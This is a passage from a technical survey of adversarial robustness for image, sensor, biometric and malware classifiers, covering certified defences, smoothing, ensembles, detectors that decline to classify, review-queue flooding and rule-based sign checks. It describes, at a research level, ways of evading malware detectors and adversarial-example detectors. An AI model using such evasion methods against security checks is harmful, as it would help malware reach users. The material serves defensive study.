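On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues' defence certified 62.1% of images and correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered ones, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. In the same comparison, Levine and Feizi's method certified 14.0% and correctly classified 44.4% of unaltered images. Xiang and colleagues' defence took 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

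These figures depend heavily on the assumed patch. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy fell from 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image to 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. Allowing any rectangle that covers 1% of the image, instead of only a square, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. The developer must choose the masks before knowing the patch, and if the patch is larger than expected, the proof no longer applies. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) similarly objects that derandomised smoothing relies on assumptions about the size and position of patches that do not always hold. In medical images, for instance, the disturbances may be irregular and spread over several regions.

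### Windows of a program file

In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) implemented the window vote described in the worked example. Their base classifier is MalConv, a neural network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's raw bytes. They trained it on single windows and counted ties as "malicious", so a malicious file needs a lead of only 2Δ.

The table shows the results for attacks that touch two windows. The budget is the longest continuous change that the certificate covers.

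| Windows | Accuracy without attack | Budget in bytes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MalConv) | 98.6% | none | none |
| 8 | 97.8% | 250,000 | 40.9% |
| 12 | 95.9% | 170,000 | 46.2% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 100,000 | 52.6% |
| 24 | 90.2% | 80,000 | 54.0% |

Much of the apparent improvement in certificates from using more windows comes from certifying against smaller changes. The 24-window version certifies 45.1% of files against a change of 240,000 bytes, only about four points more than the 8-window version certifies against 250,000. Its ordinary accuracy is more than seven points lower, because a small window may contain nothing that reveals the malware. Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the attacker can change more bytes. With 20 windows, it is 38.8% for 300,000 bytes, 21.8% for 500,000 and 1.9% for 900,000, where all 20 windows have to agree. These percentages cover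 harmless files as well as malicious ones, so they do not measure what share of the malware is safe from evasion.

The defence did better against actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. Saha and colleagues attacked 200 malicious files, using gradients from the window classifier because the vote has none. Moving pieces of code around the file, which the certificate does not cover, fooled ordinary MalConv 89.5% of the time, the 8-window version 35.5% and the 20-window version 1%. Adding optimised bytes near the start of the file succeeded 98%, 78% and 1.5% of the time against the same three models. The 78% is consistent with the proof, because the 8-window version certifies fewer than half of all files even for its smallest budget.

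Inserted bytes shift everything after them, which changes all the later windows. Gibert and colleagues solve this by padding each section of the program to a whole number of windows before classifying it. Inserted content then occupies its own windows and adds votes without changing the existing ones, so a lead of Δ votes is enough instead of 2Δ.

An attacker can still change the result by inserting enough harmless code. In the example with 13 votes to 7, adding seven windows of harmless code makes it 13 to 14. The any-alarm rule would prevent this, because no amount of harmless code can outvote a suspicious window. But if each of a harmless file's 20 windows has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the rule blocks 18% of harmless files.

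Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, tested what large insertions do. They trained 30 detectors on the same set of Windows programs and attacked them with 5,000 malicious files. In the heaviest attacks, they copied data from harmless programs into the malware, sometimes several megabytes of it. Their robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much malware a detector still catches as the changes grow. The table gives the scores for four neural networks that read raw bytes:

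| Network | No vote | Vote over fixed windows | Vote over copies with random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Voting helped the two weakest networks and harmed the other two. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the copied data fills many windows with bytes that look harmless, and that these windows then outvote the rest. Without voting, BBDnn reads only the first 100 KB of a file and therefore misses much of the inserted data, which may explain part of its high score.

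The voting versions also had an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computation, so they were tested only on files that Ponte and colleagues had optimised against other detectors. This may partly explain the gains for NGramConv and AvastConv, but BBDnn and MalConv did worse with voting despite the easier test. The highest score, 0.80, came from a model built from decision trees, which uses features designed by experts and has no certificate.

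### Votes over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee even though the attack reaches every vote. One classifier labels many copies of the same input, each with fresh random noise, and the majority label becomes the output. The guarantee holds because the noise is large compared with the perturbation, so the noisy copies of an altered image look much like those of the original. The counting rule does not help here, since Δ equals the number of copies.

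In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning class, and p is more than half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

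The formula describes the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the copies that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. If a share p of the copies falls on the right side, the unaltered input lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. Moving the input straight towards the boundary by that distance puts half of the copies on the wrong side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that, for the same p, no other arrangement of right and wrong answers lets a shorter perturbation do this.

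If σ is 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and 90% of the copies agree, R is 0.64. A perturbation of this length could change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 on the 0–255 scale.

The defender can't classify every possible noisy copy, so they classify a sample and accept a small risk that the certificate is wrong. Suppose all n sampled copies agree. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so at a risk of 1 in 1,000 the defender can only claim that p is at least 0.001 to the power 1/n. For 1,000 copies this lower bound is 99.3%, and the largest possible R at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation and raises the largest possible R to 1.9, about one and a half times as long.

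More noise lengthens the radius for a given p, but it also makes the input harder to recognise. Ponte and colleagues measured this effect on malware detectors, using noise that deletes or masks random bytes. They measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that misses no malware and raises no false alarms. Masking lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.67 for BBDnn and from 0.99 to 0.92 for MalConv. Deletion did much less harm, with scores of 0.98 for BBDnn and 0.96 for MalConv. Both methods were slow. On an ordinary processor, BBDnn took roughly 0.02 seconds per file without smoothing and about 3 seconds with random deletion, which classifies 100 copies of each file. Ponte and colleagues estimate that a certificate would need about 4,000 copies.

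Certificates for malware also cover only small edits compared with those in real attacks. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the deletion-based method, which achieves 91% certified accuracy against edits of up to 128 bytes. Gibert and colleagues object that the strongest attacks usually change thousands of bytes.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply smoothing to a list of each file's 2,381 features instead of its raw bytes. They divide the features into groups of about 50 and make 50 copies of each list. In each copy, they keep a random 80% of the groups, set the rest to zero and add noise to a tenth of the features that remain. They then classify the file by majority vote over the 50 copies.

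Removing groups at this rate cannot provide a guarantee by itself. Under Levine and Feizi's counting rule for random samples, if the attacker can affect a share Δ of the copies, the winning class needs a share of the votes greater than 0.5 + Δ. A change to a single group appears in 80% of the copies, so the winner would need more than 130% of the votes. A certificate would have to rely on the added noise or on further assumptions about the classifier. Even then, it would cover only limited changes to the features, and a small edit to a program can change many features at once.

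### Ensembles of certified models

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that researchers who trained ensembles for diversity usually tested them only against existing attacks. Randomised smoothing can certify such ensembles, because the classifier that judges the noisy copies of the input can be an average of several networks.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, found that averaging 3 to 10 networks raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best member alone on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attribute this to lower variance. Noise pushes each network's scores up and down, and averaging cancels some of this movement. More of the noisy copies then get the same answer, which increases p.

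A simple model shows how large the effect should be. Suppose a network's lead for the correct class is normally distributed across the noisy copies, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The share of correct copies is then Φ(μ/s), and the radius is σμ/s. If the leads of k such networks have pairwise correlation ρ, averaging the networks divides the standard deviation by √(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)) and multiplies the radius by the same factor. With ten members, the radius grows by 5% at a correlation of 0.9 and by 21% at 0.65. The gains that Horváth and colleagues report are therefore what one would expect from networks that react to noise in much the same way. Ten members also need ten times as much computation as one for every noisy copy.

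*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for smooth models, diverse gradients and large confidence margins are both necessary and sufficient for an ensemble's certified robustness. The paper also reports that ordinary ensembles, not trained for these properties, gained only slightly over a single model.

It is easy to see why the two properties are sufficient. Let m be the average of the members' leads for the true class, and let g be the length of their average gradient. If every member is β-smooth, a perturbation of length r leaves the ensemble with a lead of at least

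m − gr − βr²/2.

Large margins increase m, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, which reduces g. If m = 1, β = 0.5 and each member's gradient has length 1, a single member is safe up to r = 0.83. Three members with gradients at right angles to each other have g = 0.58 and are safe up to r = 1.15. The gain is 39%, compared with 73% for linear models, because diversity doesn't reduce the last term.

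The members of a certified average don't need equal weights. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) starts from a lower bound on each member's lead under any permitted perturbation. The weighted average of these bounds is a valid bound for the ensemble. Suppose that on two images member A has bounds of 1 and −1, and member B has −3 and 5. A positive bound certifies an image, so each member certifies only one. With equal weights the ensemble's bounds are −1 and 2, so it also certifies only one. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, both bounds are 0.2, and the ensemble certifies both images. The members' bounds must be on a common scale, since doubling all of a network's outputs doubles its lead without making it more robust.

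These guarantees apply when the system averages its members' outputs. A system that instead tries certified models one after another can lose the guarantee, because a perturbation can change which model decides. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) describes this danger.

### Different sensors and different traits

Some systems use separate members for practical reasons. A self-driving car may combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances by timing laser pulses, and an identity check may combine a face with a fingerprint. Their designers hope that an attacker can reach only one member at a time, but nothing enforces that limit. Even if it held, the counting rule would require a lead of more than two votes, which two members cannot produce and three can produce only if they all agree. With two sensors, a system can detect a conflict but cannot determine which sensor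 is right.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested that hope by attacking both sensors with a single object. They optimised the object so that the combined system would fail to detect it, 3D-printed it and recorded it with real cameras and LiDAR devices. The optimisation was difficult because some steps in the sensing process give no useful gradient, including the one where LiDAR software divides space into cells and summarises the points in each. The attack still worked with the car in different positions, and it transferred between methods of combining the sensors.

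The camera and the LiDAR measure different things, but both measurements depend on the object's shape, so changing the shape alters both the light that reaches the camera and the distances that the LiDAR records. A printed pattern changes an object's colours but hardly its shape, so adding a sensor that measures distance should help more against printed patterns than against changes of shape.

With biometrics, the attacker may not need to fool the second member. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) reports that one fake trait may be enough if the designer did not allow for such an attack in the rule that combines the scores. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes the common belief that an impostor has to fake every trait the system checks, and proposes that designers test this belief before deployment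 by simulating a fake face and a fake fingerprint separately.

In an invented example, a system checks a person's face and fingerprint. For each, it calculates how much more likely the observed match is for the right person than for an impostor. It multiplies the two ratios and accepts anyone who scores above 100. An impostor's own face matches badly and gets a ratio of 1/50. He also presents a rubber copy of the right person's fingerprint, which matches almost perfectly. The fingerprint gets a ratio of 10,000 because the designer estimated the ratios from impostors who used their own fingers, and hardly any of them matched so well. The product is 200, so the system lets him in.

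The face check worked correctly in this case, so the two traits did not fail together. The attack succeeded because the rule did not limit how much one trait could make up for the other.

The designer can correct this by assuming that, say, 1% of impostors bring a perfect fake. A perfect fingerprint match is then at most 100 times as likely for the right person as for an impostor. The product falls to 2, so the system rejects the impostor. Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two rules that account for how easy each trait is to fake. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), both resisted fakes better than traditional rules.

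Such a rule also makes the system less convenient. A genuine user whose fingerprint matches well but whose face matches badly, perhaps because of poor light, gets the same score of 2 as the impostor. The old rule would have accepted this user. The new rule also depends on a guess about how often fakes occur and how good they are. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* warns that testing with a few known kinds of fake is not enough, and proposes modelling a wide range of possible fakes to predict the effect of unknown ones.

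## Detecting a suspicious input and declining to classify it

When an ensemble's answer looks unreliable, the system can withhold it and pass the input to a fallback. The trigger for this is itself a classifier with two classes, "answer" and "decline", so an attacker can look for harmful inputs that fail to set it off, or for any inputs that set it off when they shouldn't.

### Coverage, selective error and harm

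*Selective classification* is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is 1 if the system answers on input x and 0 if it declines. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the system answers, and *selective error* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers on 900 of 1,000 inputs and gets 18 of them wrong has a coverage of 90% and a selective error of 2%.

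A stricter trigger for declining inputs usually lowers both coverage (the share of inputs the system classifies) and selective error (the error rate on those inputs). According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), a designer can either limit selective error and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective error. An operator with a fixed number of human reviewers has to set a minimum coverage, because the reviewers can only handle so many declined inputs.

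Neither number includes what happens after the system declines, and both are averages over inputs that nobody chose to cause trouble. Under attack, the operator needs to count the harm from every route:

harm = A·(u + t·w)·M + H·q·F

Here A is the number of attacks and H the number of harmless inputs. A share u of the attacks get a wrong answer without setting off the trigger, and a share t set it off. The fallback gets a share w of the attacks that set off the trigger wrong. M is the loss from a missed attack, q is the share of harmless inputs that set off the trigger, and F is the average loss from such a false alarm, including delay, reviewers' time and harmless inputs that the fallback blocks.

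An attacker who knows the system will either try to slip past the trigger or set it off on purpose to reach the fallback, whichever works more often. If he can slip past the trigger in 5% of attempts, but the fallback clears 20% of the harmful inputs it receives, he does better by setting it off. A stricter trigger would then help him, because it would send the fallback some attacks that the ensemble would have caught.

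### What the trigger measures

A trigger can use low confidence, disagreement, a trained detector's output, or how far the input, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training data. The disagreement can be between models or between repeated runs of one randomised network, and the detector can be an extra class in the main classifier.

Low confidence is the easiest to avoid. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just across the decision boundary, where confidence is low, so a confidence trigger catches it. But the attacker can keep going. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use an attack whose penalty for missing the target class t is

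max(highest other score − score of t, −κ),

where the scores are the network's raw outputs. The penalty keeps falling until t leads every other class by κ. If only one other class is a serious rival, a lead of κ gives t a probability of 1/(1 + e^−κ), which is 50% for κ = 0 and 99.3% for κ = 5. The attacker pays for the extra confidence with a longer perturbation, but nothing about an adversarial input forces its confidence to be low.

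Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, which together covered the other signals. The table lists four of them. Distortion is the mean Euclidean length of the perturbation, given first without the detector and then with it.

| Detector | Caught from a static attacker | Distortion for an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST 98.5%; CIFAR-10 70%, with 40% false alarms | MNIST 2.05 → 2.26 |
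| Classifier trained on inner layers | CIFAR-10 81%, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Distance from training data in the last hidden layer | Effective on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | MNIST 75%; CIFAR-10 95% | MNIST 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10 about five times as long |

The detector trained on inner layers had caught 99% of inputs from simpler attacks, but this was due more to the simplicity of the attacks than to the quality of the detector. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, had reported that a statistical test could detect when a set of 10 to 100 inputs contained adversarial ones. Against the stronger attack, the test failed on sets of 100 MNIST images and even on sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

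One detector relied on a real but superficial difference, the faint marks that ordinary attacks left in the black borders of MNIST digits. An attacker can leave the borders alone, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders. Measuring an image's distance from the training data was no more reliable. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the adversarial image looked *more* typical of its supposed class than the original did.

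The detector that relied on disagreement was the hardest to evade. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the network 30 times and measures how much the outputs vary. Carlini and Wagner first treated "detected" as an extra class, an attack that had worked against the trained detectors, but this detector still caught 60% of the inputs. They then sampled several versions of the network, each with a fixed selection of units switched off, and looked for an image that all of them assigned to the target class, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes to the images were still invisible, but finding them had become about as hard as finding inputs that transfer to an unknown network. This supports using disagreement among an ensemble's members as the trigger for declining to classify, provided that it is hard to fool the members with the same input.

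Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, because a useless detector can still have high overall accuracy.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Noticing that somebody has altered an input sounds much easier than working out what it was before. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a system with a detector is robust at distance ε on an original input x. This means that it answers correctly on x itself, and that on every input within ε of x it either answers correctly or declines. From this system one can build a classifier that never declines and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input z, it works like this:

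1. Run the system on z. If it answers, output that answer.
2. If it declines, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one on which it does answer, and output that answer.
3. If there is no such input, output a random class.

Suppose an attacker turned x into z with a change no larger than ε/2. The search in step 2 will find an input that the system answers on, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of z. If the search finds a different input z′, then z′ is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, where every answer the system gives is correct. The new classifier therefore classifies z correctly. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half that number.

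The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it declines whenever some input within ε/2 gets a different label. If an altered input is at distance ε from the original, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels that point correctly. If the altered input gets a wrong label, the two labels differ and the detector declines. The drawback is that it also declines on unaltered inputs close to the decision boundary.

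Nobody could run either construction exactly on a large neural network, since the search covers every input in a space of thousands of dimensions. Tramèr takes the result seriously because the constructions need no additional training data, and lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computation does. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known, either the detector is an accidental breakthrough or it hasn't been tested against a good enough attack.

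The check starts with a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the detector's false alarm rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% at a Euclidean budget of 4, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. This implied a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them, including feature squeezing, implied a classifier better than the state of the art. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

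The check can make a result implausible but cannot refute it, and a detector that passes may still be weak. The factor of two in budget is also a real gain. Among certified defences for CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, and one detector reached 37% at a budget of 8. An operator with a good fallback might well prefer the detector.

The proof also depends on the distance measure. It uses the triangle inequality to add the two halves of ε, and Tramèr notes that patch size does not obey that inequality. The proof also needs distances to be the same in both directions. This fails for a malware author who can add features to an app but cannot remove them, so the result does not carry over directly to such attacks.

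### A guarantee without a perturbation budget

Attackers can make large changes to an input, as when a spammer covers half of a banned picture with a coloured rectangle. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can submit any input. The guarantee requires the system to see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to classify.

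The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on labelled examples. It then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It declines to classify the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. This works because the true labelling rule also agrees with h on the training examples, so it is one of the classifiers the search could find. If h were wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would not have stopped.

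With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of wrong answers in the test batch and the share of unaltered inputs on which the system declines are both, with high probability, at most about

√((2d/n)·log₂ 2n).

The number d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. For linear classifiers it is one more than the number of features. With d = 10, the limit is 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million. In ordinary learning theory, where test inputs resemble training examples, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to d/n without the square root. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the slower rate in general.

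The theorem applies to a deployed filter only if the true rule is one that this type of classifier can express and does not change between training and use. If the best available classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both error and rejection will be below about 3.5%. Large neural networks are so flexible that the theorem's limits are unlikely to be informative for them. A filter that must answer at once has no batch to examine, although it could check the day's decisions afterwards. The limit on rejections covers only inputs that the attacker left alone, so if the attacker replaces 30% of the batch, the system may decline to classify all of that 30%.

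An experiment with handwritten letters shows why it helps to examine a batch of inputs together. The simulated attacker found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 copies of each image, all with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to decline doubtful inputs, had a selective error of 0.02% on ordinary letters. On the attacker's test set, it declined 24% of the time and its error rate was 77%. These figures seem to describe only the copies, because ordinary letters made up half of the full set. A method that judges each input separately cannot detect that thousands of them are nearly identical. A simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' approach, which trains a classifier to tell the test batch from the training data, kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low.

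### When declining has a price

Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every rejection of an altered input as a success, however small the alteration. A system can therefore score well by rejecting inputs that have barely changed. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CCAT, a method that trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial inputs and then rejects low-confidence answers. On MNIST, CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 when rejections were not penalised. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02 could make it reject the input.

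Chen and colleagues therefore charge for rejection according to the size r of the change, for instance

cost of rejecting = (1 − r/ε)²,

with a cost of 1 for a wrong answer. Declining on an unaltered input is then as bad as an error, declining on one altered by half the budget costs 0.25, and declining at the full budget is free. For each image, the attacker chooses whichever outcome costs the defender most.

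Their own defence, CPR, runs a short PGD attack on every incoming image and declines to classify the image if a tiny further change flips the label. This is in effect Tramèr's reverse construction, with PGD in place of the impossible search. The table gives the average cost on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Every method is allowed to reject 5% of the unaltered images it would have classified correctly. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

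| Method | Rejecting altered images is free | Rejecting changes of up to 5% of the budget costs 1 | Cost falls as (1 − r/ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| TRADES, rejecting low confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

The tests used adaptive attacks. Some were designed to make the system decline after a small change, and others to find a wrong answer that would survive CPR's own PGD check. CPR beat the confidence trigger by about seven points, but the attacks still succeeded on more than 40% of images. At twice the budget, CPR's loss rose to about 0.78. Here a trigger improves a robust classifier but does not replace one, and it requires ten extra gradient steps per image.

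*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) reports that a classifier trained for large adversarial changes to its inputs began to decline to classify almost every input, because changes of that size could make inputs from the two classes overlap.

### Attacks that cause delay or choose the judge

Some attackers want the trigger to fire. A *multi-exit* network saves computation by placing small classifiers after several of its layers and stopping at the first one that is confident. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) adapted methods for crafting adversarial inputs to slow such networks down. By their measure, the attack removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. In a typical deployment on small connected devices, it multiplied the delay by 1.5 to 5. A device that normally handles 100 images a second would then handle only 20 to 67,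 even if it classified them all correctly.

Other systems learn which of several experts should handle each input. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of attacks on such systems, simulates three experts for CIFAR-100 that specialise in 58, 47 and 5 of the 100 classes. Each is right 94% of the time on its own classes and guesses at random on the others. An attacker who sent every image to the expert with five classes would cut accuracy to about 6%, without changing how any expert classifies any image. Human experts are exposed to the same attack. Invisible changes to a scan may not affect how a radiologist reads it, but they can cause it to be sent to a radiologist with the wrong specialty. The study proposes a defence, SARD, which uses PGD to estimate the worst case while it learns how to allocate inputs.

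### A flood of reviews

Human reviewers can be overwhelmed in much the same way as a processor. Suppose a file-screening service works under these invented conditions:

- It receives a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones a day.
- The trigger fires on 1% of the harmless files and 80% of the malicious ones. The other 200 malicious files get through.
- Forty reviewers each check 300 files a day, so the service can review 12,000.
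- Reviewers clear every harmless file, and wrongly clear 5% of the malicious ones.

On a normal day the trigger sends 10,800 files to the reviewers, who have time for all of them. They wrongly clear 40 malicious files, so 240 get through in total. In the harm formula, u is 0.2, t is 0.8 and w is 0.05.

Now the attacker adds 30,000 harmless files, crafted to set off the trigger. Total traffic grows by only 3%, but the queue grows to 40,800, and reviewers reach 29% of it. If they pick files at random, the result depends on what happens to the rest:

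| | Malicious files that get through | Other users' harmless files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 240 | 0 |
| Flood, unreviewed files allowed | 776 | 0 |
| Flood, unreviewed files blocked | 212 | 7,059 |

Allowing the unreviewed files raises w from 5% to 72%, although neither the classifier nor the trigger has become worse. Blocking them stops the malware but lets the attacker disrupt the service. The operator could also hold the 28,800 files for later review, but the reviewers have time for only 1,200 extra files on a normal day, so they would need 24 days to clear the backlog from one day's flood.

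Reviewing the most suspicious files first helps only if the decoys look less suspicious than the real malware, and the attacker crafts both. A limit on reviews per sender is harder to get round if new accounts cost money. Spare capacity also helps more than you would expect from the normal workload. If reviewers could do 24,000 reviews a day, more than twice the usual need, the same flood would still leave 41% of the queue unreviewed, but they would clear the backlog in less than two days.

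### Whether a safe default exists

If the fallback cannot decide in time, the system needs a default. *ATRO* (2020), a method that combines adversarial training with rejection, assumes that the penalty for declining is less than half the penalty for an error. With two classes and equal penalties for either error, choosing the more likely class is wrong at most half the time, so if the penalty for declining were more than half that for an error, the system would do better to answer.

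The same reasoning extends to unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a doubtful file is malicious, M the cost of letting malware through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless file. Allowing the file costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. The cheaper of the two is most expensive when they are equal, at p = B/(M + B), where each costs

MB/(M + B).

A fallback that costs more than this, including the cost of its own mistakes, is never worth using. If M is 1,000 and B is 10, the limit is 9.9. Blocking is then a safe default because it never costs more than 10, however doubtful the file is. If both errors cost 1,000, the limit is 500 and neither default is safe. A high-cost fallback can then be worthwhile, but the system has no low-cost option when the fallback is unavailable.

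An attacker can also change p. If the system allows doubtful files by default, the attacker can make more of them malicious, and if it blocks them, the attacker can fill the queue with harmless ones. A default chosen from last month's average p may therefore be wrong on the day of an attack.

Some systems can make an error less harmful by making it reversible. A mail filter can hold a message for an hour, which inconveniences most recipients little and gives a reviewer time to check it. A self-driving car has fewer options. Chen and colleagues point out that a car that declines to read an altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over. If nobody is ready, the car can brake or keep its speed, and in fast traffic either choice may cause a crash.

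## Rule-based checks, overrides and fallbacks

A default such as "block" or "brake" is the simplest rule in a layered classifier. Engineers also write more specific rules, partly because people can read a rule and see why it fired. Such rules can play three roles:

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | The outputs of several learned models | A corrected answer, or a warning | A stop sign must have eight sides |
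| Override | The input itself, or features of it | A final answer, whatever the models say | Block any file that matches a known virus |
| Fallback | Only inputs that set off the trigger | An answer for those inputs | Slow down if the sign is unreadable |

### Checking road signs against their shapes

Road signs suit consistency checks because regulations fix their shapes and colours. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a system built on this idea and tested on 12 types of German sign. A main neural network classifies the whole image, and 18 other networks, called auxiliary models, each examine one aspect of the sign. Before the auxiliary models run, older image-processing software cuts the sign out of the background and keeps only its border or the outline of its contents. One auxiliary model,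 for instance, decides whether the border is an octagon, and another reads the digits on a speed limit.

Two kinds of rule connect these findings to the classes. In a *permissive* rule, a finding implies a class, as in "if the border is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign." In a *preventative* rule, a class implies a finding, as in "if the sign is a stop sign, the border is an octagon." Speed-limit signs all have the same round border, so a square border rules them out, but only the digits show which limit applies.

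KEMLP combines the rules in a probabilistic graph, whose nodes are the models' outputs and the final answer. Each link is a rule with a weight. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", the graph reduces to a weighted sum:

L = b ± w + (weights of permissive models that say yes) − (weights of preventative models that say no).

The main model adds its weight w if it outputs yes and subtracts w if it outputs no, and b is a constant. The probability of a stop sign is 1/(1 + e^−L).

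Suppose the main model has a weight of 2, one permissive and one preventative octagon model have weights of 3 each, and b is zero. An attacker alters a speed-limit sign so that the main model classifies it as a stop sign. The main model alone would give this answer a probability of 88%. But the preventative model detects no octagon and subtracts 3, so L is −1 and the probability falls to 27%. If the attacker also makes both octagon models detect an octagon, L rises to 5 and the rules raise the probability of the wrong answer to 99%, above the main model's 88%.

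The main model is almost perfect on ordinary images, so training the weights on those alone would give it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped its answer at random in a share of the training examples. They tried eleven values for this share, which represents how often the developer expects an attack, and reported the best one for each group of tests. An operator would have to choose a value before knowing the attack, although KEMLP also beat the models without rules when the share was fixed at one half.

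The table shows accuracy when the attacker targets only the main model. The hardened version has had adversarial training with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Change to the image | Ordinary model | With KEMLP | Hardened model | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 90% |
| PGD, budget of 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
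| PGD, budget of 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| Optimised fog | 34.2% | 62.8% | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Optimised compression errors | 27.0% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 68.7% |
| Altered contrast, no attacker | 57.6% | 72.4% | 32.0% | 66.7% |

The rules helped most against stickers, probably because stickers leave much of the border visible. That test used only 40 images, with the stickers added digitally. The rules also made up for a side effect of adversarial training, which had made the main model much worse at handling altered contrast. A network trained on images with small adversarial patches did as well against stickers without any rules, reaching 90%, and KEMLP raised this to 100%.

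### When the shape models come under attack too

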